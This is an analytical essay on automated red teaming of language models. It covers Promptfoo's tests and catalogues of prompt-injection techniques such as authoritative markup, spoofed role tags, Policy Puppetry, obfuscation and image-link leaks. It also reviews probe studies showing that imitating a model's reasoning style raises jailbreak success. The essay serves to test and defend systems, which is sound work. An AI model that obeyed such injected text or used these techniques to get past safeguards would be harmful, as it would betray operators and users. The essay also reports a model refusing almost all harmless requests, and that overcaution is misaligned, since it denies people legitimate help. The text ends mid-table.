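NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* shows the process on a small scale. Tanguy Snoeck, a consultant at the security company, built a deliberately vulnerable chatbot that could check the weather, fetch a document or send an email. The test user was allowed to use only the weather tool, but the software didn't enforce this. It put a note of the user's permissions at the start of each message and relied on the model to follow it.

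Snoeck ran three Promptfoo plugins for access control, and the grader passed 93.33% of the answers. When he read them himself, he found a failure that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. These percentages fit 15 tests, the default for three plugins, which would mean the grader missed one of the two failures.

Snoeck then added a strategy that keeps revising its prompts, and the pass rate fell to 73.3%. He describes this as a 10% increase in successful attacks, but the difference is about 13 percentage points. With 15 tests, that would be two more successful attacks, which could easily be luck. Snoeck warns that the results are probabilistic and that a strategy won't always help.

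### How widely do people use these tools?

OpenAI's developer guide recommends Promptfoo to anyone who wants an open-source tool, and offers large customers a managed service. The guide doesn't mention that OpenAI owns Promptfoo. OpenAI (2026) announced the acquisition on 9 March, subject to closing conditions, and Promptfoo's code repository now describes the company as part of OpenAI. The tool is still open source and tests other developers' models.

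In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, which announced the company's sale, founders Webster and D'Angelo wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, that 130,000 were active each month, and that its users included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. These are the company's own figures, and they probably include many people who use Promptfoo only for ordinary evaluations. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) gives GitHub stars, which users award to projects they like or want to find again. On 9 November, Promptfoo had about 27,000, garak 10,000 and PyRIT 4,800. These figures show that the tools are popular, but not how many companies regularly run hostile tests.

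The ownership also matters because, by default, an OpenAI model writes Promptfoo's attacks and grades the answers, even when the target is a competitor's model. Users can choose another model, though Promptfoo warns that some providers, such as Anthropic, may disable accounts that generate harmful test cases. A company that uses the grades to choose between OpenAI and a competitor should probably have a second model or a person check them, though none of this shows that the grades are biased.

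### Reading a coverage grid

The furniture shop can arrange its 250 results in a grid with ten rows for the plugins and five columns for the original requests and the four strategies. Each cell then holds five tests. The table below shows three of those rows, with invented numbers of successful attacks. It also includes a row and a column that the team didn't run. (Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking numbers.)

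| What the attack tries to get | Unchanged | Base64 | Leetspeak | Academic citation | Crescendo | Text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | not run |
| An unauthorised promise | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | not run |
| Insults | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | not run |
| Obedience to instructions in a document | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run |

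The grid helps the team decide where to look next. The chatbot makes unauthorised promises even when a customer simply asks, so the team should probably look at its refund instructions before testing clever attacks. Long conversations are a problem in all three rows. The zeros under Base64 may only mean that the chatbot couldn't read the requests.

A summary of these three rows would report that 13 of 75 attacks succeeded, or 17%, and would omit the untested row and column, where the chatbot may be weakest. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Columns can differ as much as rows. Cisco (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks over several messages, and the gap in success rates ranged from about 35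 percentage points in one direction, for Nova Lite, to 55 in the other, for Gemini 3 Pro.

Coverage expressed as a percentage depends on the length of the catalogue. Promptfoo's configuration guide lists 33 strategies, including Basic. With 157 plugins they make 5,181 combinations, and the shop tested 50 of them, or about 1%. Most of the rest, such as questions about drug doses, would be pointless for a furniture shop. If Promptfoo added a hundred plugins, the shop's coverage would fall even though its tests and chatbot had not changed.

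A grid like this also needs two lists that don't overlap. Maple and colleagues distinguish hazards, which are the kinds of harm a model's output could cause, from attacks, which are the ways of getting that output. Any hazard can then be paired with any attack. A list that contains both "insults" and "role-play" can't serve as the rows, because an insult obtained through role-play would belong in two rows.

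### Running the same tests again

A chatbot can become less safe even if its owner changes nothing, for example when the developer of the underlying model updates it. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* recommends running a saved set of tests every day and generating a new set every week or month. If a team generated new tests every day, it couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the chatbot or from the tests.

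Promptfoo gives an example rule that blocks a release if more than 15% of attacks succeed. For the furniture shop, this would allow 37 successes out of 250. Of those 250 attacks, 25 try to get another customer's data (five requests, each in five versions). If all 25 succeeded and every other attack failed, the overall rate would be 10% and the release would go ahead. Promptfoo also advises teams to track each category separately, and this example shows why they should set limits for categories too.

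Regression testing reuses attacks that worked before. In an example from Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy*, a team asks for five hate-speech tests. The tool writes five new ones, adds past failures, removes duplicates and keeps the five most relevant. The final five might therefore be mostly old failures, so comparing their success rate with that of five new tests would be misleading.

When a team retests past failures, the exact prompt matters more than its category. The target's name also matters, because Promptfoo looks up past failures by the label the team gave the target. A team that renames its chatbot from "v1" to "v2" would lose that history just when it was most useful.

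### Getting a finding to someone who can fix it

A finding needs a name that other teams will recognise, a severity and somebody to deal with it. Promptfoo gives each plugin a default severity, which the user can change. A leak of customer data therefore gets the same default rating whether the attacker simply asked for the data or needed an hour of persuasion to get it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has proposed a scale modelled on CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws, to rate the severity of jailbreaks. The scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). A developer could use a scale like this to decide which jailbreak to deal with first, but not which team should handle it.

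To help someone fix a problem, the test record needs to name the weakness. In NVISO's test, the three plugins tested for three kinds of access-control flaw, but the one underlying problem was that the application's software never checked a user's permissions. An engineer could fix this by adding a check before each tool runs. If the testers reported only that a persuasive request had succeeded, the report might go to people who train the model to resist persuasion. They might make some progress, but the software still wouldn't check permissions.

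### Training a detector

A detector that screens incoming messages has only the text and perhaps the earlier conversation. It therefore needs catalogue entries with observable features and many examples. A category defined by a missing permission check would not help. The detector also needs harmless messages that look like attacks, which the detector experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues lacked.

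Promptfoo includes a dataset called XSTest, which contains words with both a harmful and an innocent meaning. A chatbot that reacts to the word alone will get some of them wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

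Developers can also train the model itself on attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, alongside a group of defenders. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. This method needs a range of scenarios and a reliable way to recognise a failure, but not names for the techniques. Developers could still use a catalogue afterwards to see which known techniques GPT-Red never tried.

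### Showing outsiders what was tested

Customers and regulators mostly see test results in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. The categories in these reports are usually broad. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, has one section on jailbreaks and another on prompt injection.

Some cards divide prompt injection further, by where the hostile text enters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that GPT-Red wrote, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 separates coding from web browsing. Before safeguards, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in the coding test, and VentureBeat reports 31.5% for the browser. Customers can respond by being more careful with agents that browse the web, but a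 tester can't learn from these figures which techniques worked.

Developers also choose different categories, which makes their cards hard to compare. VentureBeat looked at the cards for three earlier models and found that Anthropic gave success rates for each kind of agent, OpenAI gave benchmark scores without that breakdown, and Google described improvements over its previous models without giving absolute rates.

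Independent benchmarks avoid this by giving every model the same tests. MLCommons measures how often a system responds safely to a set of hazardous prompts, then applies known jailbreaks to those prompts and measures again. It calls the drop the resilience gap. If a model gave safe answers to 95% of the original prompts and 80% of the altered ones, its gap would be 15 percentage points. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results for 39 models, and all of them responded safely less often under attack. It doesn't name the models, so buyers can't use the results to choose one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) names the models and ranks them by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

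The next MLCommons release, version 0.7, contained a method but no scores. MLCommons (2026) presents it as groundwork for a benchmark whose coverage can be justified to auditors. Maple and colleagues say they held back results partly because a grader's reliability may vary by type of attack, and nobody had checked it separately for each type.

The taxonomy has four main families: changes to wording or spelling, encodings, open attempts to override the rules (including role-play), and tricks with the order or arrangement of the text. Every prompt must belong to exactly one category at the lowest level, and two people working independently should choose the same one. New categories can be added, but old prompts must stay where they are. Otherwise a model's score in a category could improve only because someone had moved the difficult prompts elsewhere.

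Maple and colleagues call the taxonomy "mechanism-first", but their rules classify a prompt solely by its observable properties. Like HiddenLayer, they sort by what the attacker does to the text, not by what happens inside the model. This is sensible for a benchmark because two auditors can agree about a text much more easily than about the cause of a failure.

The taxonomy keeps its categories tidy by excluding attacks over several messages, attacks in other languages, indirect prompt injection, and prompts that combine techniques with no clearly dominant one. Promptfoo, by contrast, by default runs a strategy that chains several jailbreak techniques.

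Auditors who work from a risk register need a simpler catalogue than people who build tests. Maple and colleagues accept that lists such as OWASP's suit registers and audit reports, but find them too coarse for building tests. Promptfoo tries to serve both groups with presets that select plugins relevant to OWASP, NIST, ATLAS or the EU's AI Act, and it can arrange its reports by framework. The AI Act preset reflects Promptfoo's view of which tests are relevant, and a regulator might want others.

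An auditor also needs proof that the tests took place, which means dated results, saved prompts and the settings used. OpenAI mentioned better testing records among its plans when it announced that it was buying Promptfoo.

### One finding, three records

In one of NVISO's successful attacks, the user claimed to be new to the procurement team and asked for a confidential price list. Someone building a detector would record the features of the message, such as an unverified claim about a job followed by a request for a named file. They would also need examples of similar messages from honest new employees, who send them regularly. An engineer would record the missing permission check. An auditor would classify the attack under access control and want it to stay in that category the following year.

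These records can stop agreeing once somebody fixes the problem. After the engineer adds the check, the attack fails and the auditor's figures improve, but the model may be as easy to persuade as before. If the company later adds a tool without a check, the old attack could work again. The company could foresee this from a note of the cause, but not from the auditor's category.

Auditors need a stable set of attacks, which conflicts with testers' need for new ones. Maple and colleagues address this by dividing attacks into three tiers. The first supplies the benchmark's published results, and the other two cover a wider range for research. A company could similarly keep one fixed set of tests for comparisons over time and another that its testers can change whenever they learn of a new attack, as long as it reports the two sets separately.

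## Where do catalogues put formatting-based injection?

Formatting-based injection covers attacks distinguished by their layout, markup or special characters rather than by the content of the request. Catalogues file these attacks under several overlapping labels. Promptfoo treats formatting mainly as a way to make a request look official, HiddenLayer divides the attacks by what the attacker imitates, and a free online guide puts eight tricks under one heading.

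All these labels describe the input. A developer who has to fix a failure needs to know what went wrong, and there are at least five possibilities:

- The model mistakes one author's text for another's, such as a user's for the operator's.
- The model knows who wrote the text but defers to signs of authority in it.
- A filter and the model read the same text differently.
- Nothing in the system keeps track of a request that arrives in pieces over several messages.
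- The software that receives the model's answer handles it unsafely.

### Promptfoo's "authoritative markup"

Promptfoo's *Authoritative Markup Injection Strategy* describes a test of whether a model is more likely to comply with a harmful request when the request is formatted to look official. The tool rewrites a plain request to resemble, for example, technical documentation, a research protocol or a compliance requirement.

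According to Promptfoo, training on large amounts of documentation, specifications and academic papers "can create a bias" towards trusting formal structure. Further down, the same page states without qualification that models develop this trust during training. It cites no study, names no model and reports no measurement. Promptfoo's table of strategies lists a 40–60% increase in success rate, but it gives the same range for four other strategies, including academic citation and mathematical notation, so this looks like a rough estimate.

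The test also changes several things at once. A harmful request presented as an official security test has a new layout, a new apparent source and a new excuse, which HiddenLayer would call Pretexting. If the model complies, the tester can't tell which change caused it. Promptfoo also suggests that safety systems may look for harmful content without recognising how formatting affects the model, which would be a problem with the filter.

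Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026) describe the strategy differently, as a test for "malicious instructions embedded in markup". That sounds like a test of whether an assistant obeys a command in a web page's code instead of treating the page as data. A chatbot that answers a user's harmful question because the question looks like an industry standard has a different problem, since the user is allowed to ask the chatbot questions.

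### Do models trust official-looking structure?

Models defer to claims of authority, at least on questions of fact. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of the eight, the note changed 45–88% of the answers the model had previously got right. They varied the note's wording for five models, and a hedged note changed the fewest answers while a "verified" one changed the most.

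*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found similar behaviour in three small models answering medical questions. The models deferred more to wrong hints from people with more apparent expertise, although no prompt told them to rank people this way. They probably learned this in training, as Promptfoo suggests. But both studies varied who endorsed an answer, and neither tested markup or harmful requests.

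The evidence on layout is weaker. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed screenshots of news articles to seven models that read images and asked whether the source was credible. A publisher's name, logo or web domain could outweigh the evidence in the article, but page layout could not. Layout still had some effect, since a broadsheet design seemed more credible than a tabloid one. An official-looking request may therefore get more of its credibility from the organisation it names than from its headings.

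The nearest test of Promptfoo's claim is *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026). Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of web pages that supported the same fact, rewrote one page of each pair either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, and had GPT-5.4 answer the same question from each version. The structured version got about half a citation more per answer. Its likelihood of being cited at all was an estimated 4.5 percentage points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh changed only the layout, the results were unstable, and they don't claim to have found an effect of formatting alone.

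Yeung (2026), in the HiddenLayer article *Inside the Prompt*, makes a related claim about XML, a format that labels pieces of text with tags. Yeung writes that models follow rules in XML-like tags much better than rules in plain text because they see so much XML in training, but gives no source for this either. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) reports the opposite result from a small experiment on a system that drafts bids for contracts. When the researchers moved the system's instructions from prose into nested XML, the number of drafts that properly answered the question fell from 23 of 31 to 15 of 31. The experiment covers only one task, but it makes the general claim doubtful.

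Formatting can also weaken refusals without looking official. Earlier work had found that models refuse less often when a question is multiple choice, so *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in two models, using questions about dangerous weapons. The models settled on an answer letter early, before a refusal could build up. When the researchers disabled the components that carried the letter, refusals increased. Choosing an answer apparently competes with refusing, which resembles the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. An official form with blank fields might work for the same reason, and its official appearance might be irrelevant.

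Promptfoo's explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. A tester could compare four versions of each request: plain, with official wording, with markup, and with both. A fifth version could use the same amount of structure in an obviously unofficial form, such as a pub quiz. If the quiz worked as well as the compliance document, trust in authority would be a poor explanation.

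### Imitated role tags and imitated policies

HiddenLayer has two entries that overlap with Promptfoo's. Control Token Injection / Spoofing covers imitations of role tags and other markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Policy Puppetry covers prompts that imitate policy files, configuration files or structured rules. Lu expanded both descriptions in June 2026, and the Control Token entry now includes markers used by agents and tools.

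The control-token entry covers at least two different failures. Yeung explains that role tags normally have their own token numbers, outside the range for ordinary text. Well-designed software converts the user's message into ordinary tokens before adding the real tags, so if a user types something spelled like a role tag, the model receives it as ordinary tokens.

Some software instead recognises reserved tokens anywhere in the text, so a tag that the user types becomes a real reserved token. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning about this from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares it to SQL injection. The comparison fits this attack better than prompt injection in general, because the fault is in a particular piece of code and a programmer can fix it by turning off the recognition of reserved tokens in users' text.

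That fix doesn't help if the model responds to the imitation itself. Yeung reports that models can treat tags borrowed from other models, or even invented ones, as the start of the operator's instructions. HiddenLayer has demonstrated such attacks on commercial products, but Yeung gives no success rates. Training can make the attacks less likely to succeed, and Yeung advises operators to add controls outside the model, such as limits on permissions and human approval for risky actions.

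Reserved tokens can cause a third problem. *Token Injection*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, covers special tokens in user text that can crash the software serving the model. The crash doesn't require fooling the model, and only the software's maintainers can fix it.

Promptfoo also tests for imitated role tags, but as a plugin, not a strategy, so a report would list them among attacker goals. According to Promptfoo's *Special Token Injection for LLMs*, the plugin checks whether the target follows an injected instruction by looking for specific text in the answer. A model might produce that text because it treated the user's message as the operator's, or just because the request was harmless. Sending the same instruction without the tags would help distinguish the two explanations.

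Policy Puppetry is harder to assign. Suppose an employee gives a company's assistant false rules, formatted like a configuration file, that raise the expense limit. The assistant might attribute the file to the operator, or it might attribute it to the employee and still treat an official-looking rule as valid. In the first case the developer should improve the assistant's ability to recognise who is speaking, and in the second the assistant needs a way to check the expense limit with a trusted system. The prompt alone doesn't show which failure occurred, but experiments on role recognition can help to distinguish them.

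The same false rule can also get different labels depending on how it is written. If the employee simply wrote that the limit had gone up, the best fit would be Lasso's Fabricated Policy Assertions, an entry under Instruction Override for claims that the rules have changed. Written as a configuration file, the rule would be Policy Puppetry, and written as a compliance document, it would look like authoritative markup. The assistant may be making the same mistake in all three cases.

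Parker and colleagues sometimes group entries by the weakness each one exploits. They put forged tool calls and forged conversations together because they think both exploit models in a similar way. Imitated role tags seem to belong in the same group, since all three misrepresent who said something.

### One heading for eight tricks

*Prompt Injection Techniques*, the introduction to the online guide, describes the guide's purpose as educational and defensive. The guide's page *Formatting Tricks Attacks* describes these attacks as manipulating how text is presented rather than what it means, but not all of the page's eight subcategories fit that description.

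Scattered letters, unusual characters and number codes fit fairly well. They can get past a filter that searches for a forbidden word, while the model can still work the word out. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* describes much the same attacks by who or what they hide from, whether people, the model's guardrails or other detection systems. This is more useful for choosing a fix. Text in the same colour as the background hides from a human reader but not from a filter that reads the page's code, while an encoding may hide from both.

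Such tricks can affect a system for reasons other than a filter's mistake. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent harmful and harmless requests to four small models, replacing ordinary letters with look-alike characters. The models refused 91–99% of the harmful requests, but one of them also refused 99% of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues then sent ordinary letters inside the template that usually accompanies an encoded request. The template caused most of the loss in two models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while the characters caused most of it in a third. Converting the characters back to normal letters would probably help only the third model.

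Blank lines and lines marking the end of a text may lead the model to process what follows as a new speaker's words, or they may only push the instruction out of a human reviewer's sight. The guide gives no evidence for either effect.

Substitution codes, where the user declares that one word means another, rely on meaning more than presentation. Each word may look harmless to a filter even though the message as a whole doesn't, so the filter needs to interpret the whole message. A request split over several messages needn't contain unusual formatting. It gets past a filter that checks one message at a time, so the filter needs to check the whole conversation.

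The last subcategory covers markup that a client, such as a chat program, renders. For example, a model can include an image link in its answer, and a program that loads images automatically will contact the address in the link, leaking any private information from the conversation that the address contains. Although the model has to write the link, the leak happens when the program loads it, so the program's developer can prevent it without retraining the model. OWASP would file the program's handling of the link under Improper Output Handling, while Lu lists "downstream exploit delivery" as an objective.

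The guide recommends the same four defences for all eight subcategories: converting text to a standard format, parsing it in several ways, filtering characters and detecting known patterns. They may help against scattered letters, but they don't stop a chat program from loading an image. Removing formatting can also make a model miss what the author marked as important. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) tested whether a model could find the requirements that an author had marked in 76 real documents. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.690 when the conversion kept the marks and 0.075 when it received plain text.

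The guide's overview page, *Prompt Injection Attack Classification Framework*, defines the category more narrowly, as scattered letters, special characters, and whitespace or line breaks. It places "System level" commands under hijacking and impersonating a system under authority, although an attacker could use role tags for both.

### The labels and the possible failures

The table separates two kinds of speaker confusion, one in the software and one in the model, because they need different fixes. An assignment counts as established if it follows from how the software works or if an experiment has isolated it. The other assignments are inferences from the catalogues' descriptions.

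| What would have to fail | Where catalogues file it | Repair | Established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's separation of users' text from real role tags | Control Token Injection / Spoofing (Lu); Special Token Injection (Promptfoo, CrowdStrike) | Stop recognising reserved tokens in users' text | Yes, where the software recognises them |
| The model's recognition of who is speaking | The entries above; Policy Puppetry (Lu); blank lines and end markers (*Formatting Tricks Attacks*) | Train the model on roles; limit its permissions | Inference: a successful imitation doesn't show why it worked |
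| The model's resistance to signs of authority | Authoritative markup (Promptfoo); Policy Puppetry (Lu); Fabricated Policy Assertions (Lasso) | Train the model to judge the request itself; check claims of authority elsewhere | For wording on factual questions, yes; for markup, inference |
| Agreement between the filter's reading and the model's | Letters, characters, number codes and substitutions (*Formatting Tricks Attacks*); Prompt Obfuscation (MITRE) | Have the filter read the text as the model will | Inference until someone compares the two readings |
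| Tracking of a request across messages | Split requests (*Formatting Tricks Attacks*); multi-turn strategies (Promptfoo) | Check the whole conversation | Inference, unless the filter is known to read single messages |
| Safe handling of the model's output | Rendered markup (*Formatting Tricks Attacks*); downstream exploit delivery (Lu); Improper Output Handling (OWASP) | Stop the client from loading untrusted links and images | Yes, where the client loads them |

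The guide's single heading appears in four of the six rows. Conversely, at least three catalogues have an entry that could involve deference to authority, under three different names.

Resistance to authority may itself need to be divided into resistance to sources and resistance to users. Kumar and Chopra found one pattern in models' internal activity associated with endorsements from a source and another associated with endorsements from a user. In one model, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points, but agreement with a wrong user by only 17. Training a model not to defer to users might therefore do little to stop it from deferring to documents.

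MITRE's *Special Character Sets* is hard to place in the table because it describes an earlier step, in which the attacker finds out which markers a system uses. Keeping the markers secret would make this step harder, but it would be a weak defence on its own if models also respond to invented markers.

### Why keep a style label?

Style labels are quick to apply because a tester can see markup in a prompt without access to the model's internals, and a new colleague can learn to recognise it in a few minutes. HiddenLayer advises recording the visible technique first and the objective later, and it makes sense to leave the cause until later too. Style labels also make test generators easy to write. Promptfoo's users can add authoritative markup to a test run with one line of configuration.

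Formatting is worth testing even when nobody knows why it affects a model's responses. *RefusalBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SORRY-Bench, which found that changes in phrasing, dialect and formatting substantially altered how often models refused. A team that tested only plain requests would miss these differences.

Sorting by cause would also be impractical for anyone who tests several models. The look-alike characters in the study by Zhang and colleagues affected different models for different reasons, so an editor would have to file one test in two places or move it whenever the model changed. A label such as "look-alike characters" stays correct for every model.

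A developer who receives a failure report labelled only "formatting tricks" won't know where to start, because the label is so broad. The tester can narrow down the cause by running the attack without the filter, looking at the tokens that reached the model, and checking whether the harm still occurs when the client displays the answer as plain text. It is harder to tell whether the model was confused about who was speaking or deferred to authority, because in both cases it receives the text intact and obeys it.

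## Do attacks that look alike work alike inside the model?

Attacks that look alike don't reliably work alike inside the model. Two attacks with the same kind of markup can affect it differently, and attacks can also have the same effect when they look nothing alike. But in the best-studied case, a text's style is a large part of why the model obeys it, so the only mistake in a catalogue that sorts attacks by style may be which feature of style it uses.

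The evidence comes from experiments on models' internal activity. Ye and colleagues found a way to measure whether a model has mistaken one speaker for another.

### Measuring who seems to be speaking

A language model computes a long list of numbers for every token at each layer, or stage of processing. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. If *h* is the list for one token, the probe gives each role *r* a score of *w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ, which means it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The probe does so little computation that if it predicts something well, the model's numbers probably contain that information in an accessible form.

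Ye and colleagues wanted their probe to predict which role tags surrounded a token. In real conversations, the obvious training data, tags and writing style are correlated. Text in user tags usually sounds like a question or a request, and text in reasoning tags sounds like someone making notes. A probe trained on conversations might learn to recognise requests instead of tags, and its response to style would then be uninformative.

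They therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put copies of each passage inside the tags for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer and a tool. Only the tags differed between copies, so the probe could learn only how the tags affected the model's activity. They also added filler text so that the probe couldn't use a passage's position to identify its role.

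Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, while the user's messages scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

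The probe learned nothing about style in training, so text that sounds like reasoning must push the model's activations in much the same direction as reasoning tags do. In this conversation, style had a stronger effect than the tags.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test from the tomato conversation with 200 conversations and four open-weight models. They put users' messages inside tool tags, which imitates what happens when a web page contains a hidden command. The messages still scored 76–88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. The tags had some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, the wrong tags lowered the average user score from 99.7% to 87.6%, but the score would have fallen close to zero if the model relied on tags.

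### An attack that depends on style

A probe score is only a measurement, so Ye and colleagues also changed the text of attacks and checked whether the models still complied. An attack that imitates the model's own reasoning succeeded on about 60% of harmful requests across six OpenAI models that had previously refused nearly all of them. When another model rewrote the imitations to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

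Imitations that gave absurd reasons for complying succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for those that gave plausible reasons. Because the quality of the argument made so little difference, the prompts probably don't work by persuasion. A tester reading them might well classify them as persuasion anyway, perhaps as HiddenLayer's Pretexting, because each contains an excuse.

Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the style separately, in attacks on gpt-oss-20b:

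| What the rewriting removed | Average score as the model's reasoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| Characteristic pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| The most characteristic phrase | 65% | 42% |
| The five most characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Characteristic sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

The score and the success rate fall together. The pronoun row is a useful control, because it suggests that rewriting doesn't do much harm to an attack unless it removes something the model responds to. (The same model had complied with over 80% of requests in the main experiment, so these rates are more useful for comparison with each other than as absolute figures.)

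This is better evidence than a correlation because Ye and colleagues changed the style while keeping the argument. But it doesn't establish every step of their explanation, since rewriting a passage changes the model's activity in many ways and the reasoning score measures only one of them.

They also grouped 626 attempts by reasoning score, and success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Part of this trend repeats the fall from 61% to 10%, because the attempts include both the original imitations and the rewritten ones.

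### One command in 212 wrappings

Ye and colleagues ran a separate experiment on ordinary prompt injection, in which gpt-oss-20b worked as an agent and was asked to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command to send a file of login details to an outside server. They tested the same command in 212 different wrappings. Some stated in plain words who was speaking, some imitated the role tags of other models, and some made no claim about the speaker.

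The probe scored how strongly the command registered as user text in each case. Across 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

The kind of markup did not predict the user score well. Wrappings that presented text as the user's made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5%. Labels in square brackets were among the highest-scoring wrappings when they named the user, and among the lowest when they named a tool or the assistant. HiddenLayer's Control Token Injection / Spoofing, the entry for imitated role tags, could therefore include attacks from both ends of the ranking.

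Even in a statistical model that controlled for the claimed role, a rise of ten percentage points in the user score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. Two wrappings that both claim to come from the user can therefore differ in how well they work, and the probe detects some of that difference.

All 1,000 trials used one model, one command and one task, with ten web pages. Ye and colleagues also varied the wrapping rather than the model's activity directly, so some other effect of the wrapping could have raised both the user score and the success rate, such as making the command easier to pick out from a long page.

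### Why would a model learn the wrong cue?

A model can often produce the right answers in training without using the role tags. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* with a GPT-3.5 model they had trained to follow the ranking of roles. They gave the model restrictions and then added a line telling it to ignore them.

After the extra training, the model correctly refused 99.8% of the time when the line was in the user's message. It still refused 99.2% of the time when the line was in the system prompt, even though the operator is entitled to lift a restriction there. Before the training, these rates were 100% and 74%. The training made the model less sensitive to who was speaking, probably because it learned to react to the line wherever it appeared.

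A test that put attacks only in the user's message would have missed this and made the model look almost perfect. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model, Llama-3-8B, on about 2,300 harmless examples and used attacks only for testing. Each example had a user message that the model could treat either as material to work on or as a new request. For example, if the operator asked the model to sort questions into facts, opinions and hypotheticals, and the user asked what would happen if humans lived forever, the right answer was "Hypothetical".

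After the training, the model resisted 90% of one set of attacks, up from 10%. But it had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, regardless of who asked. When Wang and colleagues swapped the operator's text with the user's, the model's output stayed largely the same.

Adding swapped examples to the training data improved the results, but the model then relied on a different shortcut, giving priority to whatever came nearest the start of the text. In one test, putting a few general sentences before the operator's main instruction cut the defence's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Increasing the numbers that encode each token's position, without inserting any sentences, caused the same kind of failure.

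The same attack can succeed or fail depending on how the operator laid out the system prompt. An operator who moved a paragraph of background information to the top could make an old attack work again. No catalogue of prompt styles would list this weakness, because the attack itself stays the same.

Wang and colleagues tried to give the model a clearer signal by leaving a large gap between the position numbers of the operator's text and the user's. With the original training data, this raised Llama's resistance to one set of attacks from 33% to 62%. Resistance rose less on two other sets (from 33% to 37% and from 86% to 94%) and fell from 90% to 85% on a fourth. The researchers expected patching shortcuts one at a time to lead only to more shortcuts.

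Ye and colleagues found that their probe's scores similarly depended on position. A correctly tagged system prompt that started at the 100th token scored only 5% as system text in gpt-oss-20b, while untagged text near the beginning scored close to 100%.

### Changing the activity directly

If role confusion causes these failures, correcting the role signal inside the model should prevent them. Yu, Xing and colleagues tried something close to this in *Readable Before Actionable* (2026). They compared commands a user wanted carried out with the same commands inside notes the user wanted summarised, and found a direction in the model's activity that separated the two.

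In Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction also separated successful from failed attacks on agents, scoring 0.835 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Yu and colleagues altered the model's activity along it during new attacks in a simulated workplace chat, the success rate stayed near its original 34.6%. Altering activity along another direction, which they calculated from successful and failed attacks in the same setting, lowered the rate to 21.2%.

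A signal can therefore predict whether an attack will succeed even if changing the signal would not be useful. The rise from 2% to 70% in the agent trials is also a prediction, so the same caution applies.

The result doesn't refute Ye and colleagues. Their probe measured the effect of role tags, while Yu and colleagues measured whether the user had authorised a command, and the models were different. In a simpler test, Qwen only had to choose between two tools. Swapping the activity along the role direction at some later layers changed 82–98% of its choices. The same swap changed none at earlier layers, although a probe could already detect the role there.

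In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared how well several internal signals separated attacks from harmless prompts in two newer models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, using the same scale from 0.5 to 1. They adapted the role probes to measure how much untrusted text resembled system text.

| Signal | Qwen3.6: successful attacks | Qwen3.6: failed attacks | Gemma 4: successful attacks | Gemma 4: failed attacks |
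|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to system text | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
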